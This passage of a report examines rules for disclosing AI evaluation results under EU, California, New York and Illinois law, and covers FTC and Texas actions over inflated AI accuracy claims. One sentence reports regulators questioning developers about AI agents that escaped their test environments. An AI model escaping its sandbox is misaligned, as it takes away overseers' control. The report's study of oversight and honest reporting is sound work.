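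The code also requires a developer to update its report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons could include new tools, more computing time per answer, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. For example, a new scaffold that revealed a dangerous ability would be a good reason for an update.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the current model qualifies as similarly safe. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. But developers don't have to correct old scores in launch announcements or newspaper articles.

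The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some of the questions concerned independent evaluations, and the Office can test a model itself if a developer's information is insufficient.

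In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that officials were analysing the replies and had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Those questions concerned agents that had escaped their test environments, not inaccurate benchmark scores.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

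Under SB 53, these large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card containing this information is enough. New York requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers must include the results of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only a basic report, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

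The result of a risk assessment may be a conclusion rather than a benchmark score. For example, a developer might conclude that its model gives little help to someone making a weapon, yet publish few of the scores behind that conclusion. The state laws clearly cover the conclusion but are less clear about how much of the underlying test data a developer must publish.

Large developers must also send each state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In California, these go to the Office of Emergency Services and, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, are confidential. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

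| | Regulator receives | Public receives | When the developer must report again |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Relevant evaluation results, methods and sample outputs | A summary, where necessary | When the safety case weakens, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks | Results of risk assessments | For a new or substantially modified model; internal-use summaries normally every quarter |
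| New York | Summaries of internal-use risks | Results of risk assessments | For a new or substantially modified model; internal-use summaries normally every quarter |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent compliance audits. An auditor can check whether a developer followed the law and its own safety plan, but might not repeat the model's tests.

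None of these laws sets general rules for reporting mathematics or coding scores. Such a score is relevant under them only if it relates to a risk they cover.

California also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would have difficulty claiming this exception if it said its model can't carry out cyberattacks when its own tests without safeguards showed that it can. A developer that honestly reports ten failed attempts is in a better position, even if more attempts would have produced a success.

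### Evidence before the claim

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, assumes that an advertiser who makes an objective claim is also implying a reasonable basis for it. The advertiser must have that basis before making the claim. A company that advertises its product as 98% accurate based on a guess has broken the rule, even if it later confirms the figure.

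The amount of evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could cause and what experts consider adequate. If a company advertises that tests prove a figure, it needs tests that prove it. A vague boast such as "our smartest model yet" is less likely to count as an objective claim.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado sold AI Content Detector, a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs, including ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in its complaint that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

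Workado said it had developed the tool with material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) explains that, according to the complaint, the training data consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The tool might have worked well on academic writing, but Workado advertised it for a much wider range of text.

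An FTC official called the product "no better than a coin toss", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*. Whether that comparison is fair depends on the mix of texts in the test. A coin toss gets about half the answers right on any mix, but a tool that labels everything as AI-written would score 100% if all the texts came from AI. Inside Global Tech describes the test material as non-academic AI-generated content. If it contained no human writing, the 53% measures how often the tool caught AI text but not how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-written.

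The FTC proposed an order in April 2025 and approved the final version on 28 August, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports. The order bars Workado from making claims about the accuracy of its detection products unless it has what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". The order settled the allegations, so no court decided whether the 53% figure was right.

The FTC has since eased its approach to AI in at least one other case. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. That case was about what customers could do with the tool, not an accuracy claim, so the decision didn't remove the evidence requirement the FTC applied to Workado.

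### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model produces.

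The two limits are the same number, but they mean little unless we know what the company counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a severe error, 54 would be faulty. If the rate applied to individual statements, and each summary contained 50, there could be about 2,700 faulty summaries.

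Such a low rate is also hard to verify. If reviewers check *n* independent summaries and find no severe errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries, they would need to check about 300,000 without finding any, and be confident that they hadn't missed any.

Texas alleged in 2024 that the rates Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and might have violated the state's consumer protection law. Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but National Law Review reports that Pieces paid none.

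Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement doesn't establish that the advertised rate was false, but it shows what a regulator may ask of a company that invents its own metric. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

### Old and best-case scores in advertising

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead customers. Suppose a company tests a snapshot of its model in January, gets 90%, and advertises the result. In June it replaces the snapshot with a cheaper one that scores 80%, but leaves the advertisement up. Customers will probably assume that the 90% score describes the product now on sale.

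| Advertised claim | What customers may understand | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, from a snapshot it has replaced | The current product scores 90% | A test of the current product |
| "More accurate than our rival", based on last year's models | It is still more accurate | A comparison of current models |
| 77.5%, from 100 attempts per problem | It usually succeeds 77.5% of the time | The average success rate |
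| 100%, without production safeguards | The product can do this work | A test with safeguards on |

Writing "January 2026" next to the 90% would help, but might not be enough if the company knows the current product is worse. SPEC's rules are more lenient towards dated claims. Consumer protection law is concerned with what the whole advertisement leads customers to believe. A distant footnote mentioning the 100 attempts may not correct the impression a headline figure creates.

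The difference also has to be large enough to matter to customers. Many buyers may not care if a model averages 70% and its developer advertises 73%, its best score in ten runs. But the 77.5% in the table is Codex's score with 100 attempts, about twice its score with one. A programmer relying on that figure, without tests to pick out the right program, could easily buy the wrong tool.

It is well established in US law that companies need evidence for their claims, but how this requirement applies to AI benchmarks is largely untested. Workado and Pieces both settled, and the claims they had made were about the accuracy of a particular product. It is much less clear whether an exam score is enough evidence for a phrase like "PhD-level reasoning", or how much a company must explain to business customers who know about benchmarks.

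Advertising law also doesn't normally apply to a researcher or journalist who makes a broad claim about AI without selling anything. The claim "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in an abstract may be wrong about current models, but correcting it is up to the author and the journal.

### Can developers grade themselves?

Critics of the disclosure laws object that developers choose their own tests and report their own results. In an open letter, civil society groups and researchers ask the EU to develop the capacity to check developers' claims, including evaluation results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) says California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53 required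 annual independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed that requirement.

The EU's requirement for outside evaluators and the audits in Illinois partly address the objection. New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. But outside evaluators need independence as well as access to the model. Under the EU code, a developer must not control an evaluator's conclusions. An arrangement like METR's with OpenAI, in which the developer could have blocked some conclusions, might not meet that standard.

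Another objection is that disclosure rewards developers for reporting details such as sample size, settings and human baseline, even if the test is a poor measure of real danger. The EU code addresses this by requiring external validity, but officials need the expertise to judge whether a test is relevant. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter therefore supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

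Fines deter developers from false reporting only if someone is likely to discover it, and the amounts differ greatly by jurisdiction. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million maximum is 0.005% of revenue, while a 3% fine in the EU would be $600 million.

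Heavier penalties could also make developers say less. In the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes that less likely, and large developers still have to publish their assessment results when they release a model. But the law doesn't require them to discuss the subject in interviews or blog posts, so they can stay silent there.
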